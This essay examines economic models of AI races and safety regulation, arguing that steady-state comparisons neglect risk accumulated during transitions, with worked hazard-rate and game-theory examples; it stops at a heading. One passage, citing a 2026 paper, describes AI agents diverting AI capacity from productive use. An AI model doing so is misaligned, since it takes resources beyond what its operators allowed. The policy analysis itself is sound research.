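# How Economic Models of AI Races and Safety Regulation Treat the Transition Before Steady State

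## Steady states, transition paths and accumulated risk

Economic models of AI races describe mathematically what happens when several companies or countries compete to build advanced AI and each must decide how much speed to give up for safety. They developed from the patent-race models of the 1970s and 1980s, in which firms spend money on research to reach an invention first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) connects those models to the early work on AI, which showed that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. Economists use AI race models to study how regulation, such as a fine for recklessness or a subsidy for safety research, might change the outcome.

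Economists often use these models to evaluate a safety rule by comparing the steady states that developers reach with and without it, and they find less risk in the one with the rule. But developers take time to reach a steady state, and meanwhile they run the systems they have already built, with whatever precautions they have worked out so far. If the danger is greatest in those years, comparing only the steady states can leave out most of it.

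### Players, choices and equilibrium

A race model specifies the players, usually laboratories or governments, and their choices and payoffs. In an invented example, two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to work carefully or fast. A fast laboratory always beats a careful one, and two that make the same choice have even chances. The probability of a disaster that destroys the prize is zero if both are careful, 10% if one is fast and 20% if both are. If both are careful, each can expect 50. If one switches to fast, it can expect 90 and its rival gets nothing. If both are fast, each can expect 40. Each laboratory therefore does better by working fast, whether its rival is careful (90 rather than 50) or fast (40 rather than zero). As a result, both work fast and can expect only 40 each, although they could expect 50 each if both were careful.

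That outcome is an equilibrium because neither player wants to change its choice given what the other is doing. If a regulator then fines fast laboratories 45, going fast against a careful rival yields 45, less than the 50 for staying careful. Going fast against a fast rival yields a loss of 5. In the new equilibrium both are careful, and the probability of disaster drops from 20% to zero.

Economists call this kind of reasoning comparative statics. William Baumol describes it in *Statics and Dynamics in Economics* as disregarding everything in a process of adjustment except its end points. Nothing in the example takes time, so there is no year in which the fine is already law but the laboratories are still running systems they built in a hurry. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that several well-known AI race models have this form, because their players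 decide only once.

### Equilibrium and steady state

A model that includes time needs at least one state variable, a quantity inherited from the past that affects what happens next. In economic models of AI, it may be a laboratory's capability, its lead over a rival, or safety knowledge, the accumulated stock of research and preparation that lowers the danger at a given capability. Such stocks take time to build, so a new law can change a company's incentives immediately but not its staff's knowledge of how to control their current system.

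In a steady state, the variables that a model tracks stay constant or grow at constant rates. The transition path is the sequence of values they take from today's starting point to the steady state. They may never reach one, since in some races the leader's advantage just keeps growing. Much can happen along the path that cannot be seen from the steady state alone. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalls a central result of his growth model, that a country that permanently raises its saving rate ends up with higher output but the same long-run growth rate as before. To reach that higher level, it must grow faster for a while. Anyone who compared only the long-run growth rates would wrongly conclude that saving does not affect growth.

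An economy can be in equilibrium, with everyone's choices compatible, without being in a steady state, where its stocks stop changing. Harris (2004), in *Joan Robinson on "History versus Equilibrium"*, gives an example from the theory of capital. In each period firms borrow and savers lend at an interest rate that suits both, so the period is in equilibrium. But the investment adds to the stock of capital, so the next period has a different equilibrium. This continues until the return on capital falls to the minimum that savers require and investment stops. Every point on this path is an equilibrium, but only the last is a steady state. Growth theorists include the whole path in their definition of equilibrium. Acemoglu (2009), in *Economic Growth Lectures 5 and 6*, defines a competitive equilibrium as complete time paths of consumption, capital and prices from a given initial stock of capital.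 Calling a model an equilibrium model is therefore no criticism of it, though it may be open to criticism if the modeller solved only for the steady state and left out the path to it.

A steady state is not necessarily safe. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives a small example in which the state variable is a stock of AI capacity, some of which AI agents may divert from productive use. The example starts at a steady state only in the sense that capacity would stay constant if no losses occurred. The probability of a loss there is 4.88% per period. If a loss occurs, capacity is 20% smaller in the next period, useful AI services are scarcer, and the agents have a stronger incentive to use the capacity productively. The probability of another loss then falls to 2.97%. Using the steady-state figure for that period would overstate the risk by more than half.

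### Hazard rates and survival

The tool for adding up danger along a path is the hazard rate: the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. Adding the hazard rate up over a period gives the cumulative hazard. To get from there to a probability, cut the period into many short slices. The chance of surviving one slice is one minus the hazard rate times the length of the slice, and the chance of surviving them all is the product of these numbers. As the slices shrink, the product approaches a simple expression:

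probability of survival = e^(−cumulative hazard).

A constant hazard rate of 5% a year for 20 years gives a cumulative hazard of 1. The probability of survival is then e^(−1), or about 37%. The probability of catastrophe is about 63% rather than 100% because a catastrophe that has already happened cannot happen again. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) bases its analysis of technology and extinction on the same formula. It represents the hazard rate as a curve over time. The area under the curve determines the probability of survival, and that area depends only partly on the level at which the curve ends up.

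An illustration with made-up numbers shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that the hazard rate falls smoothly from a starting value λ₀ to a long-run value λ*, at a speed k:

λ(t) = λ* + (λ₀ − λ*)e^(−kt).

Two regulatory regimes, A and B, both start from a hazard rate of 5% a year. Regime A has the better steady state, with a long-run hazard of 0.2% a year against 0.5% in regime B. But A's rules take effect slowly (k = 0.1, so about 10% of the remaining gap closes each year), while B's take effect quickly (k = 0.5).

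| Years from the start | Hazard rate now, A | Hazard rate now, B | Chance of catastrophe so far, A | Chance of catastrophe so far, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.97% | 0.53% | 28% | 13% |
| 20 | 0.85% | 0.50% | 37% | 17% |
| 50 | 0.23% | 0.50% | 44% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.20% | 0.50% | 49% | 45% |
| 130 | 0.20% | 0.50% | 52% | 52% |
| 200 | 0.20% | 0.50% | 59% | 66% |

After 20 years, the cumulative probability of catastrophe is more than twice as high under regime A as under regime B. From about year 28 onward, A has the lower annual hazard, but the gap in cumulative hazard from the early decades closes by only 0.3 percentage points a year. A's cumulative hazard does not fall below B's until about year 130.

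Over a long period of T years, the cumulative hazard is close to λ*T + (λ₀ − λ*)/k. The first term is the steady-state contribution, which grows with time. The second is the one-off contribution of the transition, which is 0.48 for A and 0.09 for B. Comparative statics on the long-run hazard use λ* but omit k.

### When a catastrophe ends the game

Everything so far would also apply to floods or bank failures. Much of the AI literature is about absorbing catastrophes, which are worse because they end the game permanently and no later state can make up for them. Human extinction is the clearest example. For such events, the long-run hazard rate divides all possible regimes into two groups.

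If the hazard rate stays above some positive number forever, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the probability of survival goes to zero. Catastrophe is then eventually certain under regime A, regime B and any other rule that leaves a positive long-run hazard. A comparison of steady states can still show how long civilisation can expect to last after reaching one, but not whether it will last indefinitely.

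If the hazard rate falls to zero fast enough, survival is possible, and people bear all the risk during the transition. If the long-run hazard is zero in both regimes and the other numbers stay the same, the cumulative hazard over all time is λ₀/k. This is 0.5 in the slow regime and 0.1 in the fast one, which gives a 39% probability of catastrophe in the slow regime and 10% in the fast one. Both steady states have zero hazard, so comparing them gives no reason to prefer either regime.

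An intermediate case is a hazard rate that tends toward zero but never reaches it. Whether survival is possible then depends on how quickly the rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology grows as (1 + t)^a and raises the hazard, while safety policy improves on a fixed schedule and lowers it in proportion to (1 + t)^(−2). The hazard rate is the product, (1 + t)^(a−2), which tends to zero in all three of the following cases. With a = 0.5, the area under the hazard curve is 2, and the probability of surviving forever is e^(−2), about 14%. With a = 1.5, the hazard rate falls so slowly that the area is infinite and survival is impossible. The dividing line is a = 1, where the hazard rate is 1/(1 + t) and the chance of surviving to date T is 1/(1 + T), which tends to zero as T grows.

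It is an open question which of these worlds is the real one, so a modeller has to assume an answer or derive one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that writers on the subject have mostly asserted, with little defence, that today's danger is a passing "time of perils". They try to supply the missing argument from the way richer societies value safety. Their zero covers only man-made risk. They set natural extinction risks aside, citing an estimate that these total less than one in 870,000 a year, which is low enough to ignore over any period a regulator could care about. Much also depends on whether the danger comes from time spent at a level of technology (state risk) or from each new advance (step risk).

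Discounting gives a year of welfare less weight the later it comes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in their slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the value of the future as the integral of e^(−ρt) × S(t) × u(t), where ρ is the discount rate, S(t) the probability of surviving to date t and u(t) welfare at that date. Because S(t) multiplies the discount factor, a constant hazard rate of 0.5% a year reduces the weight of the future exactly as adding half a percentage point to the discount rate would.

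In this comparison of the two original regimes, every year of survival is worth the same before discounting. With no discounting, the value of each regime is the expected number of years before catastrophe, roughly 313 for A and 183 for B, so A is much better even though catastrophe is eventually certain under both. At a discount rate of 2% a year, A is worth about 31 years of present welfare and B about 37. The ranking switches at a rate of about 0.5%. Most economists use higher rates than that, so most of them ought to prefer B, the regime with the worse steady state. The steady state decides the ranking mainly for people who hardly discount the future, and they also have the strongest reason to care whether the long-run hazard is zero or merely small.

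### The case for comparing steady states

Economists have had good reasons for working with end points, the oldest being that they are easier to find. HET Website's *Stability Theory* quotes William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1871 that it is far easier to determine where a pendulum will come to rest than how fast it will move on the way, and that the same is true of trade. In a race with several players, each of whom must anticipate the others at every future date, a full path can be very hard to compute, and a modeller who includes one may have to simplify everything else.

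The second reason is that nobody can measure today's hazard rate from AI, and informed people disagree about it by large factors. The result of the two-regime illustration depends heavily on the initial hazard rate of 5%. If both regimes start from 1% instead, their accumulated risks are equal after 20 years, at about 10% each, and A's is lower from then on. The steady-state ranking of A over B holds for any starting value. It also isolates how a rule affects incentives for as long as it is in force, which may be what a legislator writing a permanent statute most wants to know.

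Baumol goes further and suggests that comparative statics may have done more for economic understanding and policy than pure dynamics has. He complained that economists had little evidence for the coefficients in the dynamic models of his day, and that a small change in a coefficient could turn a stable path into an explosive one. The first complaint fits AI risk models well, because there are no data from which to estimate k.

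Comparing steady states sometimes gives the right answer. If regime A works as fast as regime B, with k = 0.5 in both, A's hazard rate is below B's from the start, so the comparison is correct over every period. The comparison is also more reliable when harm is reversible. If each accident reduces output but the economy then carries on, a long enough run of better years can make up for a bad first decade. The approximation is worst when adjustment is slow and harm is permanent, and many modellers of catastrophic AI risk assume permanent harm from the outset.

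A further objection, which applies even without catastrophes, is that a steady state matters only if the system reaches it. Paul Samuelson's correspondence principle, as Baumol explains it, is that comparative statics tends to produce nonsense when the system is unstable. Baumol's example is a declining city, where falling incomes drive out middle-class residents, which lowers incomes further. Let G be the city's growth rate without this feedback, and let f be the strength of the feedback from one period to the next. The equilibrium growth rate is G/(1 − f). With G at 1% and f at 0.5, that is 2%, and raising G to 2% raises it to 4%. With f at 1.5 instead, the same formula gives −2%, and raising G to 2% appears to lower it to −4%. The algebra is correct, but a city with such strong feedback moves away from the equilibrium, so the formula does not show how a rise in G would affect its growth.

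The path an economy takes can also change where it ends up. Solow thought growth theory had compared equilibrium paths reasonably well but had not dealt adequately with departures from them. He argued that an economy coming out of a long slump does not return to its earlier path, because it has lost investment and perhaps workers' skills, and that its new path depends on how much it lost. Joan Robinson, the Cambridge economist, criticized her colleagues more broadly for confusing comparisons between equilibrium positions with the history of a process. Harris adds that Robinson did not reject equilibrium as a tool and used it herself to clear up contradictions.

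### Capital taxes: a worked case from public finance

Tax policy shows how the transition can change a steady-state result even without a catastrophe. A tax on capital income discourages saving, which leaves the economy with less capital and lower output. In 1990 Robert Lucas studied a model of the United States in which the government replaces this tax with higher taxes on wages, and the long-run gains looked very large. In his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, he gave rough estimates from this line of research that abolishing the tax would raise the long-run capital stock by 30 to 60% and long-run consumption by 7.5 to 15%.

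To accumulate that much capital, however, people must first invest more and consume less for years. Counting those years, Lucas put the overall gain at perhaps 2 to 4% of consumption, with the transition offsetting roughly three quarters of the steady-state gain. *Quantitative Evaluations of Efficient Tax Policies for Lucas' Supply Side Models* (Laitner, 1995) extended his analysis to the transition paths for a more modest reform, a 25% cut in capital taxes phased in through a carefully designed sequence of steps. It found a gain of 1 to 1.5%.

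The reform is still worthwhile in these calculations, but less so. The transition can also reverse the advice. *Optimal Flat-Rate Taxes on Capital* (Gruner and Heer, 2000) follows Lucas's model along its transition path, with the government restricted to a single, permanent capital tax rate and a balanced budget. The best rate is then above zero and depends on the rule for government spending. Only an analysis of the path accounts for the capital that people already own, and taxing that capital raises revenue without undoing past saving.

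*Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (Straub and Werning, 2020) shows that even the theory behind the long-run advice is less solid than economists had believed. A zero long-run tax on capital does not follow from the two 1980s models, by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, that seemed to establish it as the best policy. In Judd's main model, the best long-run tax is positive and substantial whenever people are fairly unwilling to shift consumption from one year to another (when their intertemporal elasticity of substitution is below one). When they are more willing, the tax does go to zero, but it may take centuries of high rates to get there.

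## One-shot models of races and safety rules

In one-shot models, each player decides once, usually at the same time as its rivals, as the two laboratories do in the invented example. These models can be detailed in every other respect, but they don't represent how the race changes over time.

### Choosing safety before the race

The best-known one-shot model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report with a journal version in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a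 disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping its precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 minus its "enmity" toward the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

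When two teams with μ = 1 and an enmity of 1 know neither their own capability nor each other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. At any shared safety level s, each team wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. A win is worth s, since the AI works with probability s, and losing is worth nothing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 less likely to work, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects balance at s = 0.5. By the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses this model, each team can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each could expect 0.5.

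If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, each sets its safety at half its capability in equilibrium. The more capable team wins, with an average capability of two thirds, so its average safety is one third and the risk rises to 67%. If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to make undercutting unattractive. With a lead of 0.2, it can set its safety at 0.2, because a rival would have to cut its own safety to zero to match the leader's score. The average lead between two teams is one third, so the risk is again 67%.

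The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster for other cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

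In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability. In that case, the teams that take risks are mostly weak ones, and a large field is less likely to have a weak winner. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

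The result about information does not hold in every later model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares the same three information settings for states developing a dangerous military technology. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises this line of work as finding that public knowledge of capabilities reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

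Armstrong and colleagues do not model how teams arrive at these safety levels. They acknowledge in a footnote that one could model a dynamic process "rather than rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium", the formal name for this kind of equilibrium. They also suggest that in such a process, each team might repeatedly trim its precautions a little in response to the others.

In the two-team example, suppose that both teams start at full safety, know neither their own capability nor the other's, and repeatedly choose the best reply to the other's last choice. Their safety ratchets down from 1 to 0.82, then to 0.70, 0.62 and 0.57, and gradually approaches 0.5. If one team finished its AI after the second round, the probability of disaster would be 30%. The equilibrium figure of 50% therefore overstates the danger of a race that ends early. The size of the error depends on how long each round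 lasts, and it can't be estimated from a one-shot model because the model has no rounds.

### The number of rivals

One-shot models disagree about how the number of competing companies affects how reckless they are. This matters because regulators often have some say over that number, through merger rules or licences. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two rivals are typically the worst case and that adding more rivals makes them less reckless.

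In Polborn's game, each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the least restricted technology. In the simplest version, where the chance of winning is proportional to power, a player who becomes 1% more powerful gains 0.25 percentage points of winning probability against one rival, but only 0.09 points against nine. The extra danger of catastrophe is the same in both cases, so a player with more rivals gains less from taking the same risk.

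In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more competitors make each team less careful when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. But only the winner's safety matters, and a team in a field of ten will probably not win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster. The two papers reach different results because Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the first developer to finish can cause the disaster, while the other paper assumes that any careless developer can. Neither assumption is obviously right for AI, and a regulator who had read only one of the papers could easily move policy in the wrong direction.

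Polborn's game also has more than one equilibrium. Having no restrictions is always one, because a player who becomes careful alone loses power without making anyone safer. There may be safer equilibria too, and Polborn suggests that players would naturally settle on the best one or reach it by moving in sequence. That may be true if they start afresh, but the game includes no moves by which an industry already in the equilibrium with no restrictions could leave it.

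### Speed, safety and the arrival date

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replace random capability with budgets. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending more on safety lowers the probability of "doom" but delays AGI.

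The model's main result is that fragmentation, which means dividing the same total resources among more firms, moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it comes. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but they still race above that size, where they expect to lose.

An invented example, much simpler than the paper's own model, produces the same pattern. Firms in an industry split a fixed pool of resources equally. Each firm decides once what fraction of its resources to spend on speed, and the rest goes to safety. A firm's chance of building AGI first is proportional to its spending on speed. AGI would take two years on average if the whole pool went to speed, and four if half did. The probability that a firm's AGI causes doom equals the fraction that firm spends on speed. If the first AGI is safe,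 the winner gets 1 and the others get 0. If it causes doom, every firm gets −1. In equilibrium with n firms, each spends a fraction (n − 1)/(3n − 1) of its resources on speed.

| Firms | Share spent on speed | Expected years to AGI | Chance of doom when AGI arrives | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10.0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 8.0 | 25% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 27% | 7.3 | 27% | −0.09 |
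| 10 | 31% | 6.4 | 31% | −0.24 |

The critical market size here is three. With four firms, each expects to lose 0.09 but keeps spending on speed. A firm that stopped while the others continued would expect to lose 0.27, because it would have no chance of the prize and would still suffer any doom that they caused. Dziuda gives this explanation in an account of the research published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach. She says that since a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part, they may as well take part and hope to win.

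The model gives an expected arrival date for AGI and shows how that date changes with market structure and resources. In the invented example, one can also plot the probability of arrival or doom over time. With two firms, AGI arrives at a rate of 10% a year, so the probability of arrival within five years is 39% and the probability of doom within five years is about 8%. The hazard rate, as defined earlier, is 2% a year until AGI arrives.

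In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose only once, at the start, how to divide their resources, so the hazard rate is the same in year one and year nine. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, therefore describes it as a static race, in contrast to Gan's own model, where safety knowledge accumulates. The firms cannot move resources away from safety in the final year because a rival looks close, or add some after an alarming test result. The model gives an expected arrival date for AGI, but it cannot show how danger builds up in the increasingly capable systems that come before, because its doom risk is the risk attached to AGI itself.

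### Policies in a one-shot race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some circumstances, including consolidation, limits on resources, commitments to go slower and a cautious public competitor. In the two-firm example, if one firm can credibly commit to spending only 10% on speed, the other's best reply is to cut its own share from 20% to about 15%. The chance of doom drops from 20% to 13%, and the expected arrival date moves from 10 years away to nearly 16. Both firms gain, with the expected payoff rising from 0.20 to 0.22 for the firm that committed and from 0.20 to 0.38 for its rival.

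This calculation assumes that the rival sees and believes a company's promise to move staff to safety work, and responds before any research begins. Real companies would need time to check whether a competitor had kept that promise, and until then they would have little reason to slow down. A public laboratory raises a similar timing problem. UChicago Harris reports that a government project that put safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. But a laboratory founded now would start years behind, and its influence would depend on how quickly it caught up.

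According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but they raise the chance of doom only when the number of firms exceeds the critical market size. In smaller markets, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

Jensen and colleagues reach a related conclusion about the price of compute, the processing power that developers buy. Each developer chooses once how much to buy and how to split it between performance and safety. If performance makes a system much harder to keep safe, doubling the compute for both uses makes the system less safe, so a higher price improves safety by making everyone buy less. If performance adds little difficulty, a higher price makes the system less safe. With identical developers,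 a price rise improves safety when θ > α/β, where α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much performance erodes safety. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Doubling all compute then lowers a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 16% at θ = 1.5 and raises them by 19% at θ = 0.5.

Jensen and colleagues also study subsidies to a single developer. A large enough subsidy puts the developer so far ahead that it can be very safe, and the probability of disaster approaches zero. A small subsidy can increase the risk because it strengthens the developer without removing the competition. They compare equilibria at different prices, but governments often phase subsidies in. If developers adjusted at each stage, a subsidy that was eventually large enough to reduce the risk could increase it while it was still small.

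### When a safety floor backfires

Most AI products pass through more than one company. A general-purpose developer builds a model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask which of the two a regulator should target. They find that a weak minimum safety standard for specialists alone can make the final product less safe.

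In the simplest version of the game, safety is the product's only attribute, and total revenue equals the final safety level. The regulator first announces the minimum safety levels. The two companies then agree on how to divide the revenue, assumed here to be an equal split. Next, the general developer brings the model up to some level of safety, and the specialist either adds to it or gives up the project. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

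Without regulation, the general developer adds safety until its marginal cost equals its marginal revenue of 0.5, which happens at a safety level of 0.25. The specialist does the same, adding another 0.25 and bringing the product's safety level to 0.5. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 on safety and keeps 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety floor f below 0.5, the level the product already reaches. The general developer can then spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to reach the floor alone. The specialist will do so as long as its half of the revenue, 0.5f, covers its cost of f², which is true for any floor up to 0.5. The general developer earns 0.5f at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earns without a floor whenever f is above 0.375. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore reduces safety from 0.5 to the floor. At 0.49,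 the example in the paper, safety hardly changes, but the general developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls to about 0.005. At 0.38, the product loses almost a quarter of its safety.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these quadratic costs, some floor of this kind exists for every division of revenue in which both companies get a share. Floors on both companies can raise safety and leave both better off. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company keeps 0.25, more than it would without regulation. Without regulation, each company wants the other to invest more but can't hold it to a promise to do so.

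In this game, the general developer always builds its model after hearing the rule, but in reality some models are already in use when a law takes effect. The specialist's side of the game shows what would happen to those models. If the floor for specialists is 0.4 and a general model built before the rule has a safety level of 0.25, the specialist still finds it worthwhile to add 0.25, so the product stays at 0.5 and the floor has no effect. Safety falls to 0.4 only when the general developer releases its next model, with no safety work in it. A regulator who evaluated the law after a year might therefore find no harm and conclude that the law had not backfired.

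Under the better rule, the specialist would have to spend 0.5625 to get from the old model's 0.25 to the required level of 1, but would earn only 0.5. It would therefore withdraw the product and wait for a safer general model. That may be acceptable or even desirable for a risky product, but the claim that both companies are better off is true only once the next model exists. If that takes two years, the specialist might go out of business before then.

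### Competition among the companies that use a model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models the same supply chain with several companies competing at the end of it and does not find that safety rules backfire. Minimum safety levels for either the provider or its customers increase investment in safety. Tsoy says the results differ because the game of Laufer and colleagues uses stylized costs and does not model competition and bargaining directly. The milder risks in Tsoy's model also contribute. Tsoy studies failures such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophes.

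Accidents cost money in this market, so a company that trains its chatbot on more safety data lowers its costs and can sell more, partly at its rivals' expense. For example, Tsoy's profit formula can give two companies selling fairly similar products a profit of 4.6 each when both have unit costs of 0.4. If one cuts its unit costs to 0.3, its profit rises to 7.5 and the other's falls to 3.6. The first company would pay up to 2.9 for the improvement, although the two together gain only 1.9. Competition therefore generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider of the underlying model, however, may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit.

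Tsoy compares what competing companies do with what would be most profitable for all of them together, holding the number of companies fixed. The result therefore does not show how safety changes as new competitors enter a market. The analysis of regulation likewise begins with the rule in place. Tsoy warns that strict rules reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market, but the game does not model a provider's month-by-month decision about whether to stay.

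### A clock without a transition path

Adding time to a model does not necessarily change this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who can deploy AGI at any moment. The value of AGI moves randomly but continuously, and the probability that it is safe rises with the time spent on safety research. The model appears to contain everything needed to trace a path.

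The player who deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. If the AGI is safe, which has probability p, the leader gets its value V minus a share S that goes to the follower. If it is not safe, both players lose D. Tan then looks for the value of AGI at which a player is indifferent between leading and following. Since both lose D in a disaster, D appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, leaving

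deployment threshold = I / ((1 − 2S) × p).

For the leader to expect a profit from deploying, on the other hand, the value has to reach

break-even threshold = (I + (1 − p) × D) / ((1 − S) × p).

With made-up numbers of I = 10, S = 0, p = 0.5 and D = 100, players deploy once AGI is worth 20, although they would break even only at 120. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". At a value of 50, for example, the leader expects to lose 35 and the follower 50, so each prefers to lead. Doubling D to 200 raises the break-even value to 220 but leaves the deployment threshold at 20, so a larger catastrophe does not deter anyone. Sharing the prize does deter players, and if the follower receives about 45% of the value, the two thresholds meet and the region disappears.

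The cancellation depends on assuming that if one player holds back, the other deploys. If both could wait, each would compare a loss of 35 with no loss, and D would matter a great deal. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their players choose before the race begins, while in Tan's game the race is already under way. That may well be right, but then the important question is how players get from the first situation to the second, and neither model covers it.

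Tan's thresholds come from what the paper calls "static strategic payoffs" and don't depend on the growth rate or volatility of AGI's value. Tan regards this as a strength because the results hold for almost any process that value might follow. The paper leaves the best time to deploy for future research.

The growth rate still affects the risk. Suppose AGI's value starts at 5 and grows smoothly, and safety research lowers the probability of disaster to e^(−0.1t) after t years. With I = 10 and S = 0 as before, the players deploy when the value first reaches the threshold. If the value grows at 10% a year, they deploy after 11 years, when the probability of disaster is 33%. If it grows at 30% a year, they deploy after little more than 5 years, when the probability is 59%. The formula for the threshold is the same in both cases, but with faster growth the players have completed less safety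 research when they reach it. One can see this difference only by following the path to deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) belongs to a different group of models, which are about the timing of deployment itself.

Tan also concludes that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of extinction, will not slow the race, because the winner still takes everything. The deployment formula suggests that players would still race after a warning shot but could deploy later. If it halved their confidence in safety, from p = 0.5 to 0.25, the deployment threshold would double from 20 to 40.

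### Models as guides to incentives

People who build one-shot models can reply that they never meant to describe a transition. Armstrong and colleagues thought their simple version was enough to give useful insights. Bueno de Mesquita says in the UChicago Harris account that the aim became to understand the incentives behind speed and safety and what governments can do to change them. On this view, the percentages in such a model are meant to show the direction of a policy's effect.

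This is a good defence of much of the work. Intuition alone would not have revealed that a safety floor set below the current level of safety could reduce safety. A simple game shows why in a few lines, whereas a dynamic model with twenty parameters might have obscured the reason. Simple models also make disagreements easy to trace. For example, they reach opposite results about the number of rivals because they differ in one assumption about who can cause a disaster.

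But the direction of a policy's effect can also depend on timing. The floor of 0.4 has no effect on products built on existing models but a harmful effect on those built on the next. A one-shot model may not show even the direction of the effect when a policy works by letting rivals watch each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh point out that questions of observability and of coordination over time do not arise in the static race of Armstrong and colleagues. Their paper opens with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused as well. Whether such an agreement could work depends largely on how soon each company would notice that another had broken it, which a model cannot capture if its players move only once and at the same time.

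## Evolutionary models and the long-run share of safe developers

In evolutionary game theory, each player follows a fixed strategy and occasionally copies another player who is doing better, rather than calculating the best reply to its rivals. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) traces the method to John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 work on animal contests. The best-known results for AI races give the share of time that developers spend being safe in the long run, not how long they take to reach that share. Such models still seem well suited to describing a transition, because strategies spread gradually in them.

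### A race of many rounds

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues model a race between two developers for supremacy in some area of AI. A developer that follows safety precautions needs W rounds to finish and incurs a cost c in each. One that ignores them avoids this cost and works at speed s > 1, so it needs only W/s rounds. In every round, the two share a benefit b from their existing products in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a much larger prize, B, which the two split if they tie.

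A developer that is unsafe throughout the race has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it is unsafe half the time, the probability is p/2. A regulator may also catch it being unsafe in any round, in which case it loses that round's benefit. Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move.

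In the main example, the prize B is 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, and unsafe developers move s = 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. In a short race of 100 rounds, the prize is so large that b and c hardly matter. Two safe developers split it and earn 50 each per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize in 67 rounds, which is worth 150 per round if no disaster occurs. If the probability of disaster p is 0.6, the unsafe developer averages 60 and the safe one gets nothing. Two unsafe developers average 30 each. Both therefore earn more when both are safe than when both are unsafe, but each earns more by being unsafe whatever the other does.

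### How imitation produces a long-run share

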